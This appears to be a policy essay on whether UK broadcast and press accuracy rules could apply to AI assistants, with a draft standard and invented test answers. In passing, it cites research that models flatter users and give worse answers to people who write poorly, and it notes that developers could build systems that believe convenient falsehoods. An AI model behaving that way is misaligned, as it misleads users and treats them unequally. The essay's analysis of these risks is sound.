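# Accuracy obligations for AI assistants modeled on broadcast and press regulation

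## Who regulates accuracy in the media, and what covers AI assistants now

An accuracy obligation for AI assistants would make the companies that run them responsible for the facts in their answers, much as broadcasters and newspapers are responsible for the news. An AI assistant here means a general-purpose chatbot or an AI search feature that writes its own answer to a user's question, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews. The United Kingdom has no such obligation. Enforcing one would involve setting a standard of accuracy, taking complaints, ordering corrections and punishing breaches, all of which the country's several media regulators have long practice in doing. Those regulators differ most in the source of their power over publishers, which matters a good deal to anyone hoping to extend their methods to technology companies.

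### Licences, charters and contracts

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has the strongest powers. *Watch this space* (2026), a UK government green paper on media policy, explains that anyone who wants to run a television channel in the UK generally needs a licence and has to be a "fit and proper person" to hold one. Statute requires Ofcom to write and enforce a Broadcasting Code, under which broadcasters must report news with due impartiality and due accuracy (accuracy appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme). Viewers and listeners can complain, and they made about 56,000 complaints a year between 2022 and 2025, on all subjects and not only accuracy. Ofcom can investigate and impose sanctions, the most serious being loss of the licence, which takes a broadcaster off the air.

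Governments began licensing broadcasters because radio spectrum was scarce, and they attached conditions to the licences. Satellite and cable eased that scarcity in the 1990s and the internet has more or less ended it, as ministers acknowledge in the green paper. Television channels still have to meet licence conditions, but much online video developed without them. AI assistants use no spectrum and their providers need no licence, so licensing them would need a different justification.

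The BBC, by contrast, operates under a Royal Charter, a formal grant from the Crown that runs for about ten years and sets out its mission and governance. Since 2017 Ofcom has enforced the Broadcasting Code against the BBC too, although viewers must normally complain to the BBC first. The current charter expires at the end of 2027, according to British Broadcasting Challenge's *BBC Charter Review*, a campaign page, so the government is now reopening the terms. The charter is part of a wider bargain in which the BBC and the other public service broadcasters accept obligations in return for benefits. The most valuable benefit has traditionally been the first five places on the television channel guide. The UK government concedes that this bargain is weakening as audiences move online and the benefits lose value.

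Nobody needs a licence to publish a newspaper. After the Leveson Inquiry of 2011–12 into press conduct, most of the large newspaper groups backed a new self-regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in 2014. IPSO's power comes from a contract in which publishers agree to follow the Editors' Code of Practice, whose first clause concerns accuracy, and to accept IPSO's rulings, including orders to print corrections. The contract also provides for fines of up to £1 million. It doesn't bind publishers that never signed, such as the Guardian and the Financial Times, which handle complaints themselves.

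Impress took the route Leveson recommended. Publishers also join it by contract, but the Press Recognition Panel, a separate body created under a Royal Charter, checks its independence and its rules, and officially recognised it in 2016. Parliament meant to push publishers towards a recognised regulator by making those outside one pay the other side's legal costs, in many cases even when the publisher won. No government brought that provision into force, and the Media Act 2024 repealed it. Impress's members are mostly small and local titles. Once the threat over costs had gone, recognition alone seems to have given big publishers little reason to join.

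Germany's Press Council, the Deutscher Presserat, has even weaker formal powers. Associations of publishers and journalists founded it in 1956, and it judges complaints under a press code that begins with truthfulness, careful research and the duty to correct errors. It cannot impose fines, and its heaviest sanction is a public reprimand, which participating publishers commit to printing.

All of these bodies need authority over the publisher, which comes from a licence that can be withdrawn, a charter that must be renewed or a contract the publisher has signed. No British media regulator has such authority over OpenAI or Google for the accuracy of their assistants' answers.

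### How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant's product also differs from a newspaper's. Every reader of a newspaper article gets the same text, written in advance, while an assistant generates each answer on request for one person.

An AI assistant is built from a trained model. Developers train a neural network on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. They then train it further on sample replies and ratings so that it responds helpfully to questions. The network retains statistical patterns from its training text, which ends at a cut-off date.

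For anything recent, then, most providers add grounding, in which software runs a search, fetches some documents and gives their text to the model along with the user's question. *The future of news*, a November 2024 report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, makes the same distinction between archive news used to train a model and live news used to help it answer, because copyright rules may need to treat them differently. The provider also gives the model instructions, which the user usually never sees, on such things as tone, off-limits subjects and how to cite sources.

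Out of all this the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. $T$ is a setting called temperature, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose someone asks which day a council votes, and only two tokens are in play: "Tuesday" with a score of 3 and "Thursday" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "Tuesday" comes out 88% of the time and "Thursday" 12%. At 0.5 the split is 98 to 2. If the right day is Tuesday, the first setting misinforms about one user in eight and the second about one in fifty, with the same model and the same question.

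Two people can get different answers for reasons other than random sampling. They may phrase the question differently, or have different earlier conversations that affect the reply. If they ask an hour apart, a new document may have reached the top of the search results, or the provider may have changed the model.

They may also be using different products. *Revealed* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR, tested four AI tools on 100 randomly generated news queries with personalisation switched off and examined more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT used the Guardian as a source in 58% of its answers. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini used the BBC, while Perplexity used it in 36% of answers and Google's AI Overviews, which appeared for only 61 of the queries, used it in 52.5%. The sample is small, but gaps that wide are unlikely to be noise. IPPR plausibly attributes them to the Guardian's licensing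 deal with OpenAI and the BBC's attempts to block AI companies from its content, so commercial terms partly determine which facts reach the model.

An Ofcom investigator can watch the programme that a complainant watched. Nobody can do that with an assistant's answer unless someone kept a copy.

### How many people get news this way

Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (September 2026) gives the most direct British figure, finding that one in five adults use tools such as ChatGPT to follow the latest news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found a lower but growing share, 10% of respondents, in a year when overall trust in news fell to 37%, its lowest since 2015. Both numbers appear in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The 10% and the one in five can both be right, because the Reuters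 Institute surveys dozens of countries and such results also vary considerably with the wording of the question and the period it covers.

News is still a minority use of AI chatbots. Two thirds of UK adults now use them, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). If figures from two separate surveys can be combined, roughly three in ten of those adults use them for news.

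### What the Online Safety Act covers

When British politicians talk about regulating chatbots, they usually mean the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces. The Act requires services within its scope to have systems that protect all users from illegal content and under-18s from harmful and age-inappropriate content (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing).

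Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) sets out which chatbots the Act covers. The Act applies to services on which users share content with each other, services that let users search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

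Grounding therefore brings many assistants under the Act. Two companies could offer the same model, one with web search and one without, and the Act might apply only to the first. For accuracy, this distinction is close to arbitrary and, if anything, backwards, because the model without search has no current documents to rely on.

The Act does not require the companies it covers to be accurate. An assistant that gives the wrong date for an election, or attributes an invented quote to a minister, has not normally produced illegal content or the kinds of content the Act protects children from. The Act's closest provision on falsehood is the offence of sending a message that the sender knows to be false, intending to cause someone more than trivial harm, and an ordinary chatbot error involves no such sender. Defamation and data protection law can cover some false statements about identifiable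 people, but not a wrong election date. Woodhouse notes that Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints under the Act, and uses them only to help judge whether a service is doing enough overall.

Parliament has changed the law since Ofcom wrote its explainer, though not on this point. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services", a term broad enough to cover every chatbot. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), ministers may use this power only against the risks of "illegal AI-generated content" and of people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, the Act's list of serious crimes. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's safety online,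 objecting in the Lords on 18 March that the power leaves out harms to children that are not illegal, does not define a chatbot and gives individuals nowhere to turn. If the power does not cover lawful harm to children, it is hard to see how ministers could use it to require correct answers about a council vote.

They have not proposed to. On 8 December 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a consultation on how to use the power. It closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are due later that year. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) asks which services the rules should cover and what those services should have to do about illegal content. The proposals include image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, with penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever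 is greater. Ministers have in mind a gap that appeared earlier in the year, when Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The changes to Ofcom's codes of practice that Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, laid before Parliament in November also deal with illegal harms, including child sexual abuse material, grooming and terrorism.

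Competition law has come slightly closer to covering accuracy. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has imposed a requirement on Google that aims to give publishers transparency, attribution and choice over how its AI search features use their content. This could help readers trace a claim to its source. But the requirement is meant to benefit publishers, and an AI Overview could credit a newspaper correctly while misreporting its article.

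### Who wants more

The most direct demand comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the alliance of Europe's public service broadcasters. At a side event of a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, it asked, according to Advanced Television, for AI companies to be enforceably accountable for how accurately their systems report the news. Its formal request to the UN meeting was milder, asking that national AI frameworks recognise public service media as a "trust anchor". The proposal closest to an accuracy duty came from another organisation at the event, the children's charity 5Rights. It wants developers and deployers to prove that AI systems affecting children are safe, accurate and effective before they reach the market. Requiring companies to prove this in advance would be stricter than anything a British broadcaster faces over its news.

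IPPR instead recommends standardised "nutrition labels" showing where an AI answer comes from and what shaped it. It also recommends fair payment for publishers and public funding for a BBC-led AI news service. Such a label would have shown ChatGPT's users that the BBC was missing from their answers, but they would still have had to check for themselves whether the answer had the Guardian's story right.

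The Lords committee came closest to making the comparison with media regulation. It concluded in *The future of news* that, because technology firms can now produce good news summaries, they are "increasingly acting as publishers and may need to be regulated as such". The recommendation that follows concerns media ownership, although people quote the sentence as if it were about standards of journalism. The committee wanted the government and Ofcom to bring online news intermediaries within the rules on how much of the news market one company may control. Its other proposals on AI dealt mainly with copyright and competition.

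Newspapers have lobbied for something similar. *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the bosses of eight national titles wrote to the prime minister in October 2026 to ask for a law that would make bots identify their operators and purpose when they visit UK websites. Publishers want to know who is taking their work and to charge for it, though better sourcing might be a side effect.

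### What ministers and companies have said

In its green paper, the UK government calls it "particularly concerning" that AI summaries come between news providers and their audiences, given the potential for inaccuracy, and cites BBC tests that found frequent errors. However, its proposals do not directly address the accuracy of AI summaries. It proposes to explore a law requiring social media platforms, and perhaps video-sharing platforms, to give prominence to trustworthy news, and to place a media literacy duty on public service broadcasters. A new taskforce will advise on labelling AI-generated content, but users of an AI assistant already know that a machine wrote its answers.

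Earlier official statements had less substance. The official reply to the Lords report pointed to the Online Safety Act, the CMA and a consultation on copyright, and *Future of News*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, found few new steps in it. In the Lords in July 2025, a minister spoke of making sure "that we get AI use up to an accurate level", as quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. She was answering a question about watermarking and explaining that she had not yet read the newspaper article behind it, so it would be a mistake to base policy on the remark.

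Ofcom prefers rules that do not depend on the technology. Olivia Ward writes in *Ofcom's 2026/27 AI Strategy* that it expects the companies it regulates to be free to use AI as long as they meet their existing obligations. A broadcaster that uses a model to write its bulletin must therefore still ensure due accuracy throughout, but the company that supplied the model has no obligations under the code if it gives the same bulletin directly to the public. Ofcom regards any change to its online safety powers as a matter for government and Parliament.

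The companies have said more about access to news than about responsibility for accuracy. In the Lords committee's chapter on AI, OpenAI presents itself as leading the way on partnerships with publishers, and Google argues for freedom to mine text for commercial as well as research purposes. Their position on accuracy is easiest to find in their terms of use. OpenAI's terms, in the version that took effect in December 2024, warned that output might not always be accurate and told users not to treat it as their only source of factual information. This leaves users to check the output themselves, and a broadcaster could not use a similar warning as a defence to Ofcom.

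## Writing the accuracy standard

A broadcaster could not use such a warning because Rule 5.1 of the Broadcasting Code makes the broadcaster responsible for accuracy. The rule requires broadcasters to report all news with "due accuracy" and to present it with "due impartiality", a separate requirement not to favour one side over another. A law on AI assistants could copy the short accuracy requirement directly, but nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what "due" means.

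### What "due" adds

Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) says that accuracy "entails getting the facts right". The word "due" determines how strict that requirement is. Ofcom's Code (2019) defines "due" only for impartiality, as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme", but its guidance applies the same definition to accuracy. What is due depends on the subject, the type of programme and channel, what the audience probably expects, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled the kind of content. The requirement is stricter for matters of particular public interest. A bulletin can presumably round off the length of a new bridge, but it has much less latitude with the result of a referendum.

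Ofcom's guidance also covers mistakes of interpretation. Broadcasters may interpret events as they see fit, but they should take care before making unequivocal statements about contentious issues, such as statistical findings or ambiguous remarks by politicians. They should also put surveys and statistics in context. People often use AI assistants to condense this sort of material into a confident sentence or two, so this advice may matter more for assistants than the basic instruction to get facts right.

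Parts of the definition would need rewriting. An assistant has no programmes or channels. It produces bedtime stories, tax advice and summaries of court rulings in the same text box, so the closest thing to a programme type is the user's request. Signalling is harder to adapt. A warning under every answer that the assistant can make mistakes gives the user no information about that particular answer. If such general warnings counted as signalling, any company could lower its own standard by adding one, so a standard for assistants would have to exclude them. Audience expectation carries over well, and a company's advertising would be good evidence of it. A provider that promotes its assistant as a research tool has little excuse for inaccuracy when someone relies on it for research.

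Ofcom (2025) revised its March 2025 guidance that October, after a High Court case brought by the channel GB News. The changes Ofcom describes all concern politicians who present the news. In June 2026, Ofcom listed no newer guidance on this part of the Code.

A more relevant change concerns the BBC's online material. Until recently, Ofcom could give only a non-binding opinion on whether it met the BBC's own guidelines. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026), published in July, proposed applying Rule 5.1 to that material, including written articles, and considering an item's age, how long it stays accessible and whether the BBC can update it. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 19 November, set out the final approach and guidance on how Ofcom will interpret the new code. Ofcom has therefore begun to work out what due accuracy means for text that readers may find months after it was written.

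The consultation also notes that, in broadcasting law, accuracy "is not a statutory requirement outside of news". Many questions people ask an assistant have nothing to do with news. If Parliament extended Rule 5.1 to assistants word for word, a wrong answer about a minister's resignation could break it, but a wrong answer about a medicine would not.

### What care consists of

The press code defines its accuracy standard by the publisher's conduct. Clause 1 of the Editors' Code requires IPSO members to "take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information". More than 55% of the complaints IPSO considers involve this clause, according to *The Editors' Codebook* (2026), the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's handbook to the code. The code does not require publishers to be infallible, but they cannot use the public interest to defend an inaccuracy, although they can use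 it to defend some intrusions into privacy.

Taking care over accuracy involves more than confirming that a source is genuine, as one IPSO ruling shows. Before the 2015 general election, the Daily Telegraph reported a leaked government memo claiming that Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, would rather see David Cameron win than Ed Miliband. Two well-placed sources had confirmed that the memo was genuine. IPSO still upheld a complaint, because the memo was at best a second-hand account, written a week after the conversation, and the paper had presented its contents as fact without contacting the people involved. An assistant that uses grounding is often in the same position, because it can reproduce a web page exactly and still mislead if the page is hearsay.

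The Daily Mail did better with a story that Tony Blair had tried to avoid giving evidence to MPs. The paper had several sources, asked those involved for comment, printed Blair's denial and presented the story as a claim. An assistant can't normally ask people for comment, but it can compare sources, include a denial and make clear when something is only a claim.

Other rulings deal with excuses that an AI company might also offer. The Express & Star wrote a report of a drugs conviction in advance and accidentally posted it before the jury had reached a verdict. The jury went on to acquit. IPSO held that the accident did not make the breach less serious and stressed that publishers needed systems to prevent such errors. An AI provider that blamed a false answer on random sampling could expect a similar response. The magazine That's Life said it had read an article back to the woman whose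 story it told, but it had no proper record that she had approved the text, and IPSO gave the read-back no weight. Under a similar rule, an AI company would have to carry out checks and keep evidence of them.

Clause 1 also requires the press to "distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact". The Rutherglen Reformer broke this rule when it reported as fact that a leaflet about Jehovah's Witnesses made false claims. Local critics had said the claims were false, but the paper had not established this. A model that shortens text can easily make the same mistake by leaving out "critics say", which presents an opinion as fact while changing little else in the sentence.

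The BBC's own guidelines are broader because they apply to all its output, not just news. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that the newest edition, in effect since 1 September 2025, puts impartiality before accuracy and adds emphasis on how programme-makers should use AI. The BBC's *Section 3*, from an edition of the Editorial Guidelines that was online in 2011, is no longer in force but still describes careful work well. Staff were supposed to prefer first-hand sources, be reluctant to rely on a single one, cross-check facts, and identify sources so that audiences could judge them. They were also supposed to give a baseline for statistics, because a problem that doubles from one person in two million still affects only one in a million.

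Its most useful instruction for AI assistants covers claims that can't be fully checked. BBC staff who could not verify something sufficiently had to say so and attribute it, and they were supposed to be open about what they did not know. A language model writes equally fluent sentences whether or not it has good evidence for them, so its users don't get the hesitation they might notice in a person. The caveat has to be specific. "I found this date on a fan site and could not confirm it" helps the reader, but readers soon stop noticing a disclaimer attached to every sentence.

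### A duty to take care or a duty to be right

Anyone drafting a standard has to choose between a conduct duty and an outcome duty. A conduct duty requires reasonable care, so a company can meet it even if an error gets through. Under an outcome duty, the error itself is a breach, however careful the company was. Rule 5.1 is closer to an outcome duty because it concerns the accuracy of the news as reported, although the word "due" softens it. Clause 1 combines the two by imposing a duty of care and a separate duty to correct significant inaccuracies.

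A complaint by the technology company Dyson shows how the combination works. Mail Online had reported that Dyson's move to Asia meant it would no longer be a British-registered firm. The claim came from a respected international press agency and had appeared, unchallenged, on many other websites. IPSO found no failure of care because the publisher had acted reasonably in relying on the claim. It still found a breach because the publisher did not offer to correct the inaccuracy once it came to light.

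Under a conduct duty, a regulator would examine how an AI company works, including whether it tested the assistant before release on the kinds of questions people really ask, whether the assistant searches for current documents when the answer may have changed, and what the company did about the last hundred confirmed errors. A competent developer can meet this duty. But a company can document its work well and still produce mediocre answers, and a user who got a wrong answer can't tell whether the company was careless.

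An outcome duty is simpler for the user, who only has to produce the answer and show that it was wrong. But an assistant that gives ten million factual answers a day, 99.9% of them free of significant inaccuracy, would still break the duty 10,000 times a day. No newspaper or broadcaster has ever had to operate under a rule like that. Because the software generates words partly at random, the company can't promise that a question it answered correctly yesterday will get the right answer today. If every breach brought a fine, the company's safest policy would be to answer as little as possible.

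American courts have mostly declined to impose even a duty of care on publishers of inaccurate information. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) lists several cases that rejected liability for negligent misstatements, including *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 appeal over a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers fell seriously ill. The legal scholar Jane Bambauer explains these rulings partly on the ground that nobody owes strangers a general duty to publish accurate information. Some courts, however, have found liability where the false statement concerned an objective, verifiable fact.

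Defamation is the main exception, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that it can deal with language models without any new rights, legislation or regulation. That may well be true of defamation, where liability already depends on whether someone communicated a damaging falsehood intentionally or negligently. But most factual errors damage nobody's reputation, so this is no reason to do without an accuracy duty.

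The IPSO arrangement looks like the better model for assistants. The provider would have to correct any significant error, however careful it had been, while penalties would depend on whether it had taken reasonable care. Users would get the benefit of an outcome duty without exposing the provider to 10,000 fines a day.

### Proposals written for AI

The idea of a truthfulness standard designed for AI goes back at least to *Truthful AI*, by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021). Laws against lying often depend on an intention to deceive, and it is unclear what that would mean for a machine. Evans and colleagues considered a rule against damaging falsehoods, but thought the damage would be too expensive to trace and likely to be missed where people never discover they were misled. They also considered requiring AI systems to be honest, in the sense of stating only what they believe.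 That would mean finding out what a system believes, and a developer who profited from a falsehood would have a reason to build a system that believed it.

They proposed to judge the statement itself. Since no system can be right every time, the standard would prohibit "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as "unacceptably likely to be false". One way to write this down is to let $q(s)$ be the probability that a good current system, after a reasonable check, would give to statement $s$ being false. The statement is negligent if

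$$q(s) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the highest risk of falsehood that the regulator will accept. A regulator could set $\tau$ at 10% for film trivia and 1% for election dates, which would put Ofcom's "due" into numbers.

The earlier example of the council vote, in which the model usually answered "Tuesday" but sometimes "Thursday", shows how the test might work. Asking the model the same question twenty times would show that "Thursday" was the less common answer, so a provider that let it through had skipped an easy check. But the check fails if the model is consistently wrong, as it may be if the council moved the vote after the training text ended. Only a system with web search would catch that error. The result therefore depends heavily on which system the regulator uses for comparison, and companies would certainly argue about that choice.

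The standard falls between a conduct duty and an outcome duty. The test is whether someone could have avoided the error, but the regulator can judge this from the statement and from what current technology can do, without inspecting the company's procedures. The standard also becomes stricter as the technology improves. Evans and colleagues noted that GPT-3 would repeat popular misconceptions, such as a broken mirror bringing seven years' bad luck. The same wording would therefore have set a lax standard in 2021 and a much stricter one in 2026.

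For enforcement, they suggested adjudication bodies to rule on challenged statements and certification bodies to assess whole systems. Adjudication resembles what IPSO does, but certification has no obvious counterpart in press regulation, since nobody certifies a newspaper as truthful before it goes on sale. They worried most about political capture, in which whoever controls the arbiter of truth uses it for censorship or propaganda. They therefore wanted rules that cover only egregious untruths, leave AI systems free to suggest unconventional theories, and do not tie adjudicators closely to precedent. Ofcom and IPSO, however, use past decisions as guidance, and companies would probably want the same predictability.

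In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found that EU law contains only limited duties to tell the truth, confined to particular sectors, and argued for a new one on the providers of language models. They were concerned about "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident answers with subtle errors, missing context or poor references, whose damage to shared knowledge accumulates over time. A rule against egregious untruths would miss most careless speech, as would IPSO's test of significance, which considers one article at a time. A threshold low enough to catch every subtle error would overwhelm the regulator with trivial complaints. The regulator could instead measure small errors across a large sample of answers and keep individual rulings for serious ones.

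In the research behind the EBU and BBC's 2025 toolkit on news integrity in AI assistants, journalists judged answers mainly on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context. The British codes have close equivalents for all of these except sourcing, with context coming under the ban on misleading information. The sourcing criterion goes further than Clause 1, which does not require a newspaper to show readers where each fact came from. The stricter criterion makes sense because a newspaper reader at least knows whose reporting it is, while an assistant may combine information from a government website and an anonymous blog in one sentence.

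### The objection that accuracy is not truth

All these proposals treat accuracy as a worthwhile goal. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that regulators already rely on it too much, though they do not oppose making models more accurate. They object that accuracy often means agreement with a fixed set of reference answers, whereas truth also depends on justification and context and is often disputed. A model can match the reference answers and still oversimplify, flatter the user or suggest a consensus that does not exist. They also mention models that give worse answers to people who write with typos or poor grammar. Newspapers cannot have this fault because they print the same text for every reader.

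They add what they call the accuracy paradox. As a system becomes more reliable, people trust it more and check it less, so the remaining errors do more harm. If $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong and $r$ is the share that users accept without checking, and the two are independent, then the share that misleads someone is

$$m = e \times r$$

In an invented example, if 10% of an assistant's answers are wrong and users accept 10% of answers unchecked, 1% of answers mislead. If the error rate falls to 2% but users now accept 60% unchecked, 1.2% mislead. The assistant is five times as accurate but misleads users slightly more often. Li and colleagues make a conceptual case, and whether trust rises that fast is an empirical question, but the arithmetic shows that this effect is possible.

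The best reply is that media regulators use a broader sense of accuracy than the one the objection attacks. IPSO, which has no reference set, asks what a publisher can substantiate and whether the presentation misleads, and it can do this without settling the underlying dispute. It rejected a complaint about a Sunday Telegraph column that described scientists' adjustments to temperature records as "wholesale corruption". IPSO decided that an opinion piece could select its evidence, and it did not rule on the climate data. Many scientists would call that far too lenient, and an assistant answering a factual question should not get the same freedom. But the case shows that a regulator can enforce accuracy without declaring an official truth. A great many practical questions, such as the date of an election, do not raise the philosophical difficulty at all.

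The codes also partly answer the paradox. How much accuracy is due depends partly on what the audience expects, so a provider whose users have stopped checking has to meet a higher standard. Under the old BBC rule about admitting what staff could not verify, users would know which answers to check, which ought to lower $r$ where it matters. The objection still holds in one respect, because someone has to decide which findings are seriously disputed and which merely have noisy opponents. The political capture that Evans and colleagues fear would most likely start with that decision.

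### A draft standard

A short standard for assistants could combine these ideas as follows.

1. Care. The provider takes reasonable care to stop its assistant presenting false or misleading statements as fact, and keeps evidence of what it did.
2. Due accuracy. An answer gets its facts right to a degree appropriate to the subject, the request and what the user could reasonably expect. The degree rises where an error could affect someone's vote, health, money, liberty or reputation. General warnings about mistakes do not lower it.
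3. Currency. An answer about something that changes is correct when the user receives it, or gives the date of its information.
4. Quotation. Words in quotation marks match the source, and a paraphrase keeps the source's meaning.
5. Fact and opinion. An answer separates established fact from disputed findings, opinion and guesswork, and points out anything important that the assistant could not verify.

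An answer would break the last four rules only if the inaccuracy was significant, and the provider would then have to correct it. The provider would be penalized only if it had failed to take care. IPSO's decisions on two complaints about pictures suggest how to judge significance. The Daily Express illustrated a story about children with shotgun certificates with a child reaching for a handgun, and IPSO found this significant because it suggested that police were licensing handguns to children. A picture of illegal machine guns on an Express website story about firearms laws was also wrong, but IPSO did not find it significant because it only showed readers that the article was about guns. In both cases, significance depended on whether the mistake changed what a reader would believe about the subject of the story.

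The table gives five invented answers on which to test the draft.

| What the user wanted | What the assistant wrote | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| In April 2026, the date of the Welsh Parliament election | Thursday 14 May | Polling day was 7 May |
| The name of the leader of Eastmere council | Priya Shah | She resigned three weeks earlier and the council chose Tom Ellis |
| The transport minister's words on rail fares | "We will not raise fares" | She said "We have no plans to raise fares this year" |
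| What research shows about a four-day week | A study proved that it raises output by 8% | The study reported 8%, but only among firms that volunteered, and two later teams dispute the result |
| A short story set in London in 1950 | The hero takes the Victoria line | The line opened in 1968 |

The wrong polling date is the clearest breach of the due accuracy rule of the five. The subject is of high public interest, there is a single right answer, and a person who believed the assistant would turn up to vote a week late. Whether the provider also failed to take care depends on what caused the error. If its software never consulted an official source on election questions, it probably failed to take care. If the official page itself showed the wrong date that morning, the provider is in Mail Online's position in the Dyson case and only has to correct the answer.

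Naming Priya Shah as council leader breaks the currency rule, although it would have been correct a month earlier. A newspaper article that named her then would not become inaccurate when she resigned, because it carries a date and readers can see that it is old. The 2011 BBC guidelines allowed news stories to stay in an archive for this reason, but required pages that users would expect to be topical to be kept up to date. An assistant writes its answer when the user asks, so the user takes it to describe the present. The answer would have complied if it had said "Priya Shah led the council as of last March". The error is significant if the user wants to write to the council leader, but may not be if an answer about the town's history mentions her in passing.

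The altered quotation breaks the quotation rule because it turns a statement about present plans into a promise. Removing the quotation marks would not help, since the paraphrase would be just as wrong. Ofcom found a breach of Rule 5.1 for a similar mistake in *BBC News at Six* (2022), in which a reporter misstated Alex Salmond's view on whether Nicola Sturgeon should resign. The provider would also struggle to show that it had taken care. Software can compare quotations with the source document quickly and at almost no cost, so a provider needs a good reason not to run the check.

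The answer about the four-day week is harder to judge. Its figure matches the study, so a test that compared the two would pass it. It still breaks the rule on fact and opinion, because "proved" presents a disputed result as settled and the answer leaves out the reason for the dispute. A caveat several paragraphs later might not fix this. IPSO ruled against the Sun's front-page headline "Queen Backs Brexit" because the article underneath did not support it, and users are likely to read the first line of an answer much as they read a headline. Adjudicators would sometimes disagree about such cases. They should not expect every answer to include an opposing view, which Ofcom does not require of news stories either. An answer should mention a specific criticism of the method from two research teams, but it doesn't need to mention one angry blogger. If the user had asked for a speech in favour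 of a four-day week, the assistant could have left the critics out, though it would still have needed to get the 8% right.

Including the Victoria line in a story set in 1950 does not break the due accuracy rule. The user requested fiction and knew that the assistant was making things up, so very little accuracy was due. The BBC treated drama in a similar way, accepting invented dialogue and characterisation but asking programme-makers not to unduly distort the known facts about real people. If the user then asked whether the hero could really have made that journey in 1950, an assistant that said yes would break the rule, because it would be answering a factual question.

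## Deciding which answers are covered and who is responsible for them

An accuracy duty for assistants needs to specify which answers it covers. British broadcasting law applies its accuracy duty to news, and has operated for two decades without defining "news".

### Ofcom's test for news

Parliament left "news" undefined in the Communications Act 2003 and applied the accuracy requirement to news "in whatever form". Ofcom leaves it undefined too, because genres and editing techniques change, and decides case by case from a programme's content and format. Its guidance lists typical signs of a news programme:

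- a newsreader speaks directly to the audience
- the programme works through a running order or a list of stories, often short ones
- reporters or correspondents deliver packages or live reports
- video items alternate with items from reporters

Ofcom does not count current affairs as news. Signs that a programme is current affairs include a longer format, long video reports, and extensive discussion or interviews with guests. A programme can lack some of the signs of news and still be news, and being on a rolling news channel does not by itself determine whether it is news.

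Almost everything on these lists describes how a programme looks and sounds. Someone who asks an assistant what happened in Parliament today sees no newsreader or reporter. At most, the answer might resemble a list of short stories. If the user then asks why a minister resigned and argues about the reply, the exchange starts to resemble extensive discussion, which on television points to current affairs. But the user still wants facts about the day's events. Ofcom wrote the test to distinguish two kinds of television, so it would need a different one for text, such as whether the answer makes a claim about recent events or about who holds public office now. The statutory phrase "in whatever form" could stay.

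### Topic, function or size

A wider duty could apply by topic, covering news, elections and health but not recipes or film trivia. This targets the errors that do the most harm. But a company has to classify requests before it can treat them differently, and people rarely state their topic. For example, someone who asks "Is the clinic on Mill Road open on Thursday?" may need a vaccination or may be planning to vote there because the clinic is a polling place.

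Suppose that 5% of an assistant's ten million daily answers concern news, and that the company's software correctly labels 95% of the news answers and 95% of the rest. It catches 475,000 news answers and misses 25,000. It also labels 475,000 other answers as news, so half of the answers it labels as news are about something else. Unnecessary checks on answers such as recipes cost little. The missed news answers matter more, because the company could defend errors in them by saying that its software had not recognised the question as news.

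The duty could instead depend on what the assistant is doing. It would be better to cover every answer that makes factual claims in reply to a request for information than to cover only grounded answers. Errors in grounded answers are fairly easy to prove, because a checker can compare the answer with its source documents. But a company could escape a duty limited to those answers by switching off search, as it can under the Online Safety Act. Under the wider duty, grounding would affect only how much checking counts as reasonable care.

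The duty could also apply only to services above a certain size. This is the easiest limit to administer, and the UK has just used it to extend accuracy rules to companies that had never had to follow them.

### The streaming precedent

Until 2026, streaming services based in the UK had to follow fewer rules than television channels, and Ofcom did not oversee Netflix, which is based abroad. The Media Act 2024 allowed ministers to designate popular services as "Tier 1" and hold them to a stricter code. The UK government's *Statement on designation of Tier 1 Video-on-demand (VoD) services* sets the threshold at more than 500,000 average monthly users in the UK. Ministers expected this to cover over 20 services, including Netflix, Disney+ and ITVX.

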